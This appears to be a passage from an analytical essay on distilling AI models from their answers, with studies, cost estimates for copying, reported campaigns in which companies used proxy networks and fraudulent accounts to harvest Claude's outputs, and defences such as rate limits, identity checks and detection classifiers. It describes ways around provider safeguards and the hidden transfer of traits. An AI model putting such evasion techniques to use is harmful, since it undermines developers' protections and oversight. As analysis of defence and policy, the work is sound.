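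The student later tried the same tasks again without help. For every token it wrote, the software calculated two probabilities with the student's own weights, one with the saved success in view and one without. Training then made tokens more likely if the saved success had raised their probability. The team combined this with rewards for completing tasks, and training covered 6,400 attempts in total. On 640 test tasks, without access to the teacher, the scores were:

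| Type of task | Student before | Student after | Teacher | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 77.3 | 92.2 | 100.0 | 66% |
| Coding | 27.3 | 36.7 | 78.1 | 19% |
| AutoResearch | 46.1 | 55.5 | 83.6 | 25% |
| General | 39.8 | 66.4 | 91.4 | 52% |
| Visual | 36.0 | 48.2 | 50.4 | 85% |
| Average | 45.3 | 59.8 | 80.7 | 41% |

The student's new score was furthest behind the teacher's in coding, where most of the gap remained. A larger student, with 9 billion weights, improved only from 54.2 to 61.3 on average.

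Rewards account for part of the improvement. A student of the same size trained on task rewards with no teacher scored 54.2, so the teacher seems responsible for about 6 of the 14.5 points. Five other methods that use only a teacher's text did worse than rewards alone, averaging between 47.2 and 51.2. Among them, the discriminator method from *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* scored 48.9 when the student first trained on the teacher's answers and 15.5 when it didn't. Luo and colleagues designed the test, the reward-only method and the winning method, so an independent comparison might put the methods closer together.

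The students also improved on outside tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, the 4B student's score rose from 23.1% to 28.0%. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, a set of software problems, it rose from 11.2% to 16.5%. Both gains are small in absolute terms, at about five percentage points.

*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) shows how much the teacher's visible reasoning matters when a student learns to use websites. A student trained on complete records, including the reasoning, succeeded on 41.5% of tasks in the WebArena test, compared with 33.6% for one trained on the actions alone. Training on reasoning cut off partway was worse than training on none, with success rates of 31.0% and 26.8% for two different lengths. When the researchers let the teacher think for longer, the student's success rate fell to 24.4%. They suspect that the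 teacher then did more of its reasoning out of sight and wrote down less of it.

When trained on actions alone, the student achieved about four-fifths of the success rate it reached with full reasoning. A protocol that hid its model's reasoning would slow a copier down but still leave it with useful data.

Students also tend to fall further behind on tasks unlike those they trained on. In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), a student with 8 billion weights solved 9 of 44 unfamiliar tasks in one run and 11 in another, while its teacher solved 20. The student had trained on only 37 of the teacher's successful attempts, which may explain some of the difference. On a separate set of 18 hard tasks, the best students had trained on reasoning capped at 1,500 characters, and students trained with longer or shorter limits did much worse.

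### Traits in unrelated outputs

Distillation can also pass on traits that the copier never asked about, which Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers prompt a teacher to have a trait, such as a favourite colour, and then ask it for sequences of numbers that have nothing to do with colours. A student trained on the numbers often becomes more likely to name the teacher's favourite colour. Sometimes the student picks up a different, related trait even more strongly.

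*Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) looks for the cause in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher trains only on the ten. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher and trains only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on pictures of random noise. It still learns something about digits. The study tests whether this happens because the extra outputs contain information about the digits or because the shared starting weights give both networks a common internal layout.

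A network with three weights shows why the starting point could matter. Suppose it multiplies its input by w to get h, then gives u × h as its useful output and v × h as its meaningless one. At the start, w = 1, u = 1 and v = 2. The teacher's training raises w to 3, so for an input of 1 its outputs are 3 and 6. If a student has the same starting weights and adjusts w until its meaningless output is 6, it ends up with w = 3, and its useful output is also 3. A student that started with v = −2 instead would need w = −3, and its useful output would be −3.

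The same reasoning works for larger networks if the teacher has moved only a short distance from the start. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights and J the table of rates at which the outputs change with the weights. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about J·Δ. One step of training on the squared difference changes the student's weights by a small positive multiple of Jᵀ·J·Δ. The dot product of this change with Δ is the same multiple of |J·Δ|², which is never negative. So the step either moves the student's weights in the direction of Δ or leaves them unchanged in that direction, whatever the inputs were about.

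If a protocol publishes its starting weights, as an open training recipe might, customers can start their students from the same weights. The students could then, in principle, learn something from any answer the model gives, so a rule against certain kinds of question would protect less than it appears to. The UPM's transforms probably wouldn't prevent this, because a model trained with orthogonal transforms should behave like one whose weights had stayed in the original layout.

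This would probably not give a customer much capability. The argument about Δ holds for small changes to the weights, but training on hundreds of billions of tokens changes them enormously. In the experiment with colours, the model had finished pretraining before it was given a trait, and the student acquired a preference rather than a skill. Jagielski and colleagues found that shared starting weights made image students only slightly more similar to their teacher. The risk seems greater if a protocol improves a published model, because every customer could then start from weights already close to the final ones. A protocol that trains from scratch could avoid the issue by keeping its random starting weights secret, though this would make it less open.

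### What the lag of open models can tell us

The effects of distillation might also be visible across the market. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about that far apart on the index. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and about 7 points, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025.

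If distillation let anyone copy a closed model quickly, we would expect open models to lag only briefly behind closed ones. Developers of open models also have much less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and it considers distillation and talent as ways such companies might keep up.

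Epoch AI measured a four-month lag between closed and open models, but we can't infer from it how much distillation helps open developers keep up. Open developers also hire skilled researchers, read published work and train on their own data, all of which shorten the lag. Nobody has observed the same companies without access to closed models. Without that access, the lag might have been five months, which would make distillation almost irrelevant, or eighteen. Closed developers may also keep their best models unreleased for a while, in which case their true lead is longer than the public one.

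The figure also depends on the tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months for a test in which models reason about photos of partly built furniture. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. The private results may overstate the gap somewhat, since people often run open models through outside providers, which can make them perform worse. Doubling Epoch AI's overall estimate would put the lag nearer eight months. If open developers had trained towards the public tests, the gap would be larger on private ones, and distillation aimed at well-known kinds of question could have the same effect.

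### Which capabilities pass

The studies are hard to compare exactly because they use different tests and starting points, but the share of the gap with the teacher that students close differs greatly between kinds of capability. In the two R1 rows below, the starting score comes from the 920-example study and the teacher's score from Muennighoff and colleagues.

| Study | Teacher and student | Training data | Test | Before → after (teacher) | Gap closed |
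|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gudibande and colleagues, broad | ChatGPT, LLaMA 13B | general conversations | Wikipedia facts | 20 → 15 (31) | −45% |
| Gudibande and colleagues, targeted | ChatGPT, LLaMA 13B | 6,000 pairs | Wikipedia facts | 20 → 27 (31) | 64% |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 examples | AIME 2024 | 26.7 → 50.0 (60.0) | 70% |
| *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* | R1, Qwen2.5-32B | 920 examples | AIME 2024 | 16.8 → 61.2 (79.8) | 70% |
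| *DeepSeek-R1* | R1, Qwen2.5-32B | 800,000 examples | AIME 2024 | 16.8 → 72.6 (79.8) | 89% |
| Tang and Yang, skill | specialized Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-4B | 799 prompts | contest mathematics | 17.4 → 23.9 (43.8) | 25% |
| Tang and Yang, facts | specialized Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-4B | 809 prompts | facts from 2026 | 11.3 → 9.6 (84.6) | −2% |
| Luo and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.5-4B | 6,400 attempts | long tasks | 45.3 → 59.8 (80.7) | 41% |

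Students most easily acquire a teacher's style and general manner. The student models that Gudibande and colleagues trained to imitate ChatGPT became less toxic because they copied the way it declined harmful requests. Students also readily learn step-by-step reasoning in mathematics when they start from a capable base model and can learn from the teacher's reasoning. They acquire large amounts of factual knowledge slowly because the copier has to collect it piece by piece. Small students, at least, acquire only part of a teacher's ability on long coding tasks, and students do worse on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones.

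A student that matches its teacher on a test may still lack abilities that the test doesn't cover. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that most distillation research treats an equal score as proof that the student kept the capabilities its users need.

The most important measurements for unextractable protocols seem to be missing. No published study appears to have distilled a leading closed model on long agentic tasks and compared the student with both its teacher and an identical student trained without one. There is also no distillation experiment on a protocol-trained model. The results of such an experiment might differ from those above, because the models these protocols have trained so far are small and a customer could probably find an open model that is already as good.

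## What an equivalent model costs to make

Distillation can transfer much of a teacher model's capability to a student model, especially in mathematics. It threatens a protocol only if making the student also costs much less than training the original. The excludability ratio compares these two costs, but Long and colleagues do not apply it to customers who only send queries.

### How the ratio works

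Calculating the ratio requires a performance measure P, a tolerance ε and a compute measure C. For P, Long and colleagues suggest perplexity on held-out text from the model's own training dataset, with a tolerance of 0.5, or perplexity on an independent dataset. If M̂ is the protocol's model and M′ the attacker's, the two are equivalent when

|P(M̂) − P(M′)| ≤ ε.

C can be the number of calculations (FLOP), the hours of graphics-processor time (GPU hours) or the cost of the compute in money. The excludability ratio is then

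E = C(M′) / C(M̂).

C(M̂) is the compute needed to train the protocol's model from scratch. C(M′) is the compute the attacker needs to get an equivalent model, including what they use to take part in the protocol. If the original took 50 million GPU hours and the attacker's model took 10 million, the ratio C(M′)/C(M̂) is 0.2.

Read literally, the condition excludes a copy that is better than the original by more than the tolerance ε. If ε is 0.5 and the original has a perplexity of 19, a copy with a perplexity of 17 fails. Long and colleagues presumably meant that the copy must be at most ε worse, and the examples below use that reading.

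The definition also assumes the best possible attack, so testing a single attack gives only an upper bound on the ratio. The 60% that Long and colleagues measured for retraining mismatched stages is such a bound. A cheaper way to make an equivalent model would lower the ratio even if the weights stayed secure.

Long and colleagues think a ratio above 0.1 is very likely out of reach for individual attackers and coalitions, since a tenth of the compute for a very large model is still enormous. Long's much stricter 2024 definition amounts to a ratio above 1, so the 60% result falls well short of it.

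### What a tenth of the training cost amounts to

Whether 0.1 is out of reach depends on the size of the original bill. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert calculations into money with the formula

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU hour.

The cost estimate assumes a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 calculations per second, a utilization of 15–35% for pretraining and a price of $1.50–3.00 per hour. At 25% utilization and $2 per hour, an hour buys about 8.9 × 10^17 calculations.

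By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per weight per token. Training Pluralis-8B, which has 8.6 billion weights, on 500 billion tokens would take 2.6 × 10^22 calculations, or about 29,000 GPU hours. This would cost roughly $58,000 in a datacentre and probably more over the internet.

| Cost of training the original | A tenth of it |
|---|---|
| $58,000 (estimate for Pluralis-8B) | $5,800 |
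| $100 million | $10 million |
| $1 billion | $100 million |

Plenty of individuals could pay $5,800, so the threshold is a weak barrier for the models Pluralis has trained so far. For the largest models it excludes individuals but may not exclude companies. Denain and Wu report that the Chinese developer MiniMax spent $141 million on research and development compute in the year to September 2025, and that its competitor Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. Either could have paid even the cost in the last row, though MiniMax would have had little left for anything else.

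The most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Using Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds that the record cost has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, about doubling every year. An older Epoch AI study, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models*, measured growth of 2.4 times a year since 2016 and projected runs of over a billion dollars by 2027. Growth since GPT-4 therefore seems slightly slower than the earlier trend.

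### A customer is missing from the list

Long and colleagues go through several ways to extract a model and discuss the ratio for each:

| What the attacker does | Ratio |
|---|---|
| trains a new model with the open code and data | 1 |
| breaks the protocol's security and takes all the weights | 0 |
| collects every stage over time, with no transforms in place | close to 0 |
| collects many stages, with no transforms in place, and trains the rest | depends on how much training the rest needs |
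| collects every stage along with the transforms that connect them | not given, but success is extremely unlikely |
| calculates the bridges from activations | close to 0, but impractical in their view |
| collects mismatched stages and retrains them | at least 0.6 in their test |

Most of these attackers run machines inside the protocol. The list omits a customer who sends questions and trains a student model on the answers. The formal definition also excludes this customer, because it describes M′ as a model the attacker derived from participating in the protocol.

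However, the formula does not depend on how the attacker obtained M′, so it applies equally to a customer. Money is the most convenient measure of compute here, because the calculations behind each answer run on the participants' machines and the customer's payment covers them.

### An illustrative bill

In this illustrative example, a customer buys 16 million exchanges of 2,000 tokens each, and the protocol charges $10 per million tokens. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes the same number of exchanges to three companies combined.

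- Tokens: 16 million × 2,000 = 32 billion
- Queries: 32,000 × $10 = $320,000
- Training the student: $5 million
- Total: $5.32 million

If the original cost $100 million to train, the ratio is 5.32 / 100, or about 0.05. That is half of the 0.1 threshold.

The assumption of 2,000 tokens may be too low, since a single exchange in a coding task can include long files and error messages. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, for a total of 150 to 400 billion. The price could also be higher. *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* describes a session that cost $7.18 with Kimi K3, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It estimates that, at list prices, the same mix of tokens would have cost about $11.96 on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and $23.92 on its Fable 5. If $10 per million tokens is a fair price for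 a model like Opus 4.8, a model priced like Fable 5 would cost $20 per million.

| Tokens per exchange | Price per million tokens | Cost of queries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $10 | $0.32 million | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | $10 | $1.6 million | 0.07 |
| 25,000 | $10 | $4 million | 0.09 |
| 25,000 | $20 | $8 million | 0.13 |

The last row crosses the threshold, but a copier may need far fewer tokens. DeepSeek fine-tuned its R1 students on 800,000 examples, which Epoch AI puts at around 4 billion tokens. At $10 per million, those would cost $40,000. The Center for New American Security's *Adversarial Distillation* (June 2026) puts R1's own fine-tuning data at 6.4 billion tokens, which would cost $64,000.

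The $5 million for the student is probably more than is needed if the student only imitates saved text. By the formula above, one pass over 32 billion tokens with a student that uses 200 billion weights for each token takes about 43,000 GPU hours, or $86,000. The rest of the money would go on failed attempts and reinforcement learning. Interconnects points out that most of the cost of reinforcement learning comes from generating text, which the student has to do itself, so a copier can't buy this text from the teacher. Training a strong student on long tasks could therefore cost far more than $5 million.

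Some researchers leave out the cost of training the student. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) limits an attacker's queries and distinct prompts, and treats all computing on the attacker's own machines as free. In the example, only the $320,000 for queries would count, and the ratio would be about 0.003. This makes sense for testing a defence, because a provider can limit queries but can't control the attacker's computers. It would be misleading as an estimate of what a copy costs, however. A defence that doubled the number of queries would double the attacker's cost by this count, but would raise the full ratio only from 0.053 to 0.056.

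### Who pays for the base model

The student in the example starts from a base model that someone else has already trained. If the customer also had to pay for the base model, at $60 million, the total would be $65.32 million and the ratio about 0.65, roughly twelve times as high as without that cost.

The lower figure, which leaves out the compute used to train the base model, is the right one for judging whether a copier can afford to compete with the protocol. Long and colleagues define the ratio using the compute required to produce M′, which could be read to include the base's training. But they introduce the ratio to find out whether a small group could afford to make an equivalent model, and a copier who downloads a free base pays nothing for its training, so that expense can't deter them.

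The higher figure is better for judging how much training the teacher's answers replaced. Distillation saved about $35 million of the original $100 million, and the free base saved another $60 million. Counting the full saving of about $95 million as a leak through the protocol's outputs would exaggerate what customers can extract from it.

If the protocol had started from the same free base, it might have needed only the remaining $40 million, assuming the base saves its full $60 million cost.

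| Who gets the base for free | Copier's cost | Original's cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| the copier only | $5.32 million | $100 million | 0.05 |
| both | $5.32 million | $40 million | 0.13 |
| neither | $65.32 million | $100 million | 0.65 |

The middle row matters to people deciding whether to contribute to a protocol. If a good base model is free, paying $100 million to train from scratch is hard to justify unless the result is much better. Customers can also use the free base, so they will pay only for what the protocol's model does better.

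Epoch AI's evidence on how much compute distillation saves comes closer to including the compute used to train the base model. Epoch AI concludes that distillation could bring a developer close to the broad capabilities of the best models with several times less compute, but doubts that the saving reaches tenfold. In one of its examples, Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size while using a sixth of the tokens (a ratio of about 0.17). Distillation was only one part of the Olmo 3 pipeline, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as the most that distillation could account for. Olmo 3 was also compared with similar open models, which is little evidence of whether it equals its teachers.

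Free bases may not always be available. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba keeps its best models closed while releasing most of the others, whereas Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek released R1. If developers stopped publishing strong models, new copiers would have to pay for a base, and the ratio would move towards 0.65. They could still use the bases already released, but those would fall further behind, and a student that starts far behind its teacher needs much more than fine-tuning to catch up.

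However, only one copier has to pay. The Center for a New American Security warns that once one Chinese developer has copied an American model's capabilities, others can freely distill from that developer's model. If the first copier publishes the student's weights, everyone else gets them for free. A hundred companies could also split the $5.32 million in the example and pay $53,200 each.

### What the original really cost

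Denain and Wu calculated what share of companies' spending on research and development compute went to final training runs, the ones that produce released models. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024, and 9.6% of it went to final runs. The share was 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. The rest went to things like experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

If the protocol's $100 million run were 9.6% of its development spending, the total would be just over $1 billion and the copier's ratio would fall to 0.005. That total is too large a denominator for an open protocol, because the training recipe is public and anyone training an equivalent model from scratch can also skip most of the experiments. The final run alone is fairer, and Long and colleagues use it as well. The total matters more to the people who paid for the experiments, because sales have to cover that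 spending too.

Copiers also need experiments. According to Interconnects, researchers have seen many cases where training on a teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse, and finding out which outputs help is itself a research problem. Denain and Wu expected companies that learn from others to spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai doesn't, so we can't tell from the three companies how much experimentation a follower can avoid.

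A ratio based on compute also omits salaries. In Epoch AI's older study, research staff made up 29–49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Counting salaries on both sides would barely change the example's ratio if a copier can manage with a much smaller team, but would raise it noticeably if distilling well takes the same expertise as training from scratch.

### How close is close enough

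The ratio of copying cost to original cost has no definite value without a tolerance for how far the student may score below the teacher. For example, a teacher that cost $100 million might score 80 on some test. Its student reaches 72 after the copier has spent $5 million and 77 after $15 million, and then stops improving. The ratio is 0.05 at a tolerance of 8 points and 0.15 at a tolerance of 3. At zero tolerance, distillation gives no ratio because the student never reaches 80. The copier would need other training to close the gap, and might do no better than training from scratch.

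Epoch AI's estimate of a several-fold saving assumes that a student keeps about 95% of the original's performance across a range of domains. The students that DeepSeek built from Qwen2.5 models, with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights, show how much that choice matters. The table gives the smallest of them that reached a given share of R1's score, calculated from the figures that Epoch AI lists:

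| Test | R1's score | Smallest student with 95% of it | Smallest student with 85% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 97.3% | 7B | 1.5B |
| AIME 2024 | 79.8% | none | 14B |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.5% | none | 32B |

Judged by MATH-500, a student with 7 billion weights is equivalent to R1, but none of these students is equivalent on the science questions in GPQA Diamond at the same tolerance. Epoch AI found a similar difference in compute, with distillation saving several times the pretraining compute on GPQA Diamond and several orders of magnitude on MATH. It sees so large a difference as a reason not to rely on single tests.

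The tolerance matters without distillation too. In 2021 an academic team built RoseTTAFold, an attempt to reproduce DeepMind's protein structure model, AlphaFold 2, from limited public information. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10^21 calculations and AlphaFold 2 took 3 × 10^21, a ratio of about 0.47. But RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard measure and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%, so the ratio compares equivalent models only if a ten-point difference is acceptable.

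Perplexity suits the attack that Long and colleagues tested because the attacker is trying to restore the same network, with the same vocabulary, and perplexity steadily tracks the progress of the repair. The 60% figure still depends on the target chosen. It is for a copy with a perplexity of 20, while Meta's original has a perplexity of roughly 19, so the copy would not yet be equivalent under the suggested tolerance of 0.5.

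Perplexity is a poor measure of a student trained on answers because it averages over all tokens, including the many that are easy to predict. If a copy matches the original on 98 tokens out of 100 and gives each of the other two only 37% of the probability the original gave it, the average loss rises by 0.02 and a perplexity of 19 becomes about 19.4, which is within the tolerance. But if those two tokens are a digit in a calculation and a function name in a program, the copy could get many more answers wrong.

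Perplexity also depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so the perplexities of two models with different vocabularies aren't directly comparable. A student model fine-tuned on worked solutions may get worse at predicting ordinary web text while getting better at the work customers pay for.

Task scores are closer to what customers pay for, but developers can train towards well-known tests. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may be especially prone to this. A useful ratio for a customer's student would therefore need a broad set of tasks, some of them unpublished, and a tolerance based on how much worse a model can be before buyers reject it. The tolerance could be tight for a protocol whose customers need the best answers, and much looser for bulk work such as sorting emails, where a cheaper student might replace the original despite being worse.

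### A copy that arrives late

A copy takes time to make, and the protocol can sell access without competition from it in the meantime. The ratio leaves this out. Let m be what the trainers earn per million tokens after serving costs, V the number of tokens sold per year, in millions, and L the years before the copy arrives. Until then the trainers earn

m × V × L.

In the earlier pricing example, the protocol charged $3 per million tokens, of which $2 covered serving and $1 repaid the trainers. If it sells 100 trillion tokens a year, the trainers earn $100 million, which is what training cost. A copier with the model in one datacentre can serve it for $1 and charge $1.50. The protocol can't match that price without losing money on every query, so in the worst case all its customers leave at once.

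| Copy arrives after | Trainers have earned | Share of training cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $8 million | 8% |
| 4 months | $33 million | 33% |
| 12 months | $100 million | 100% |

A year's delay is enough for the trainers to break even. With a four-month delay, they would need to earn $3 per million tokens instead of $1, which means charging $5. The higher price would hardly affect the copier, whose 32 billion tokens would cost $160,000.

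The copier also has to recover its costs, and the ratio determines how many sales that takes. At $1.50 per million tokens, the copier earns 50 cents per million. To recover $5.32 million, it must sell about 10.6 trillion tokens, which is what the protocol sells in 39 days. If it also has to pay for a base model, recovering the total of $65.32 million would take nearly 16 months at that rate, and a newer model might replace the copy before then. But the copier could charge $2.50, still below the protocol's price, and recover the money in a little over five months. Centralized serving is so much cheaper in this example that a ratio of 0.65 slows a competitor down but doesn't necessarily keep it out.

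Copiers seem able to start collecting answers quickly. According to the Center for a New American Security, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its queries to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Training a new base model would take longer, and Epoch AI uses three months as an example. A copier who already has a base model can skip that step, but still has to clean the data, train the student and probably run reinforcement learning. Anthropic, which is an interested party, says competitors can acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time needed to develop them. Interconnects doubts that distillation's effect on how quickly Chinese developers catch up would be easy to measure.

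Competitors also catch up without distillation. The academic team behind RoseTTAFold took about seven months to approach AlphaFold 2's accuracy, and several companies built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. Distillation therefore costs the trainers only what they would have earned between the date a rival copies the model and the date it would have caught up anyway. If a rival would have matched the model after seven months, and distillation lets it do so after three, the trainers in the example earn $25 million instead of $58 million. They lose $33 million to distillation, but even without it they would have recovered little more than half of what they spent.

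## Whether a protocol without an owner can stop distillation

Companies that sell access to private models have more ways to stop copiers than a protocol without an owner would, yet competitors have still collected those models' answers on a large scale.

### What companies have reported

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, accused three Chinese AI companies of training their own models on Claude's answers. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

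| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | long tasks with tools, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and tool use |

Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the companies went through proxy services that resell it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' queries with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same actors. It traced the metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's queries fitted its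 product roadmap. The post doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

Anthropic said it had built software to detect suspicious traffic, shared technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and tightened checks on the educational, research and startup accounts that copiers used most. It was also developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for training.

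The disclosure doesn't measure how much the students improved. MiniMax held almost 90 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek, but the experiments with R1 showed that the first thousand examples can raise a student's scores more than the next several hundred thousand.

Later disclosures gave much larger numbers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, over 23 million in the same months to Moonshot, and over 12.1 million in two weeks of July to DeepSeek. Not all of these exchanges directly produced training data. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned the answers as if their own models had written them. Zhipu (Z.ai) used most of its 3 million exchanges, which Anthropic counted over ten days, to clean up reasoning it had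 already collected. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but gives no figures.

OpenAI has made similar accusations. In February it warned a US congressional committee that Chinese companies were using third-party routers to get around its restrictions, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. In September it accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

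The same month, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) went further, naming six firms and describing distillation as the core of their development strategy. At least one part of its evidence is weak. It says DeepSeek collected data from American models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1. GPT-5 can't have helped train the original R1, though it may have contributed to later versions.

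### The replies, and an objection to the word "attack"

China's foreign ministry called the American accusations groundless and stigmatizing, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026). In July talks, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that they told American officials they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. Moonshot has issued a denial about its Kimi K3 model.

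Others found it hard to sympathize with Anthropic. In *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, Lichtenberg (2026) notes that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries to train its models.

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, objects to the term "distillation attack". He thinks the wrongdoing is using fake identities and tricking models into revealing reasoning their developers meant to hide, which he would call jailbreaking or abuse. Training on a stronger model's answers is normal practice, and he points out that the Olmo models, which he helped build, learned from a mix of open and closed models. When a lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk answered "Partly." Lambert fears that rules against "distillation" would hurt academics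 and small companies in the West, while Chinese companies would probably carry on.

Most of what Lambert calls abuse is a way around restrictions that a permissionless protocol wouldn't have. It would have no banned countries and no accounts to fake, so a copier could buy access and ask questions. Lambert considers that normal practice, and it is enough to train a student model.

### Identity checks and rate limits

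A rate limit caps how many queries one account can make in a given time. The reported campaigns show how little that achieves when copiers can open many accounts. The figures for Alibaba from April to June come from a letter to senators that Ofonagoro (2026) describes in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, and the others from Anthropic's September report:

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
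|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, customers' requests | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 | about 860 |

A programmer could easily make 26 requests in a morning. A limit of 100 requests a day would have affected only the last campaign, and Alibaba could have kept up its peak rate by using 30,000 accounts. A limit low enough to stop the others would make the service useless for ordinary work.

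Identity checks are meant to make additional accounts expensive. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. It hasn't published how much this reduces copying. When it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Identity checks also don't prevent copying from conversations that honest customers have already had. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company SenseTime bought records of such conversations from data vendors. The checks also reduce honest customers' privacy and may shut out those without acceptable documents.

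In a protocol, an account would be a cryptographic key, and anyone can generate a thousand keys for free. Limits per key would therefore have no effect unless each key represented a different person. Cryptography can enforce a limit without revealing who is asking. Suppose every customer registers a secret once and may make 100 queries a day. With each query they send a tag,

tag = H(secret, date, i), where i is a number from 1 to 100.

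H is a function that turns its inputs into a string from which nobody can work out the secret. The customer also sends a mathematical proof that the tag comes from some registered secret and that i is between 1 and 100, without revealing which secret. Participants refuse any tag they have already seen. After 100 queries the customer has no valid tags left until the next day, and no participant can tell which queries came from the same customer.

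But somebody still has to make sure that each person registers only once, which means inspecting documents, faces or something similar. A proxy service could also pay thousands of people for the use of their secrets. And registration would conflict with Long's original goals. In the 2024 article that proposed credentials, Long wanted access to require only an internet connection, and he gave guaranteed public access as one reason to build such protocols.

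### Detecting suspicious use

A single query from someone copying a model can look harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for expert data analysis with complete reasoning, which any business might send. The prompt becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic therefore looks for repetitive prompts and for accounts that share payment methods or have synchronized traffic. It also runs classifiers trained to recognize extraction attempts.

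Nobody has published detection rates. The best public evidence that the companies' defences as a whole have some effect is indirect. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of a model called GLM-5.5, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One unnamed person familiar with the matter said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. If so, the safeguards helped delay GLM-5.5 but didn't keep Z.ai out of the market. The company released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that same month.

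Classifiers that detect copying also flag honest customers. Suppose a service handles 10 billion exchanges, 16 million of them from copiers. A classifier that catches 99% of copying and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary use would flag 15.8 million exchanges correctly and 99.8 million incorrectly, so only about one flag in seven would be right. Companies can reduce false alarms by combining many signals before they close an account, and Anthropic says it tries to attribute suspicious activity to an organization instead of banning accounts one at a time.

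Participants in a protocol would struggle to combine signals in this way. If there are 10 copies of the first stage, each machine receives about a tenth of the prompts, so participants would have to pool records of customers' conversations to find a pattern across hundreds of keys. They would also lack payment details and staff who can share information with cloud providers. A dishonest participant could leave out the records of their own queries, and the pooled records would be excellent training data for a student model.

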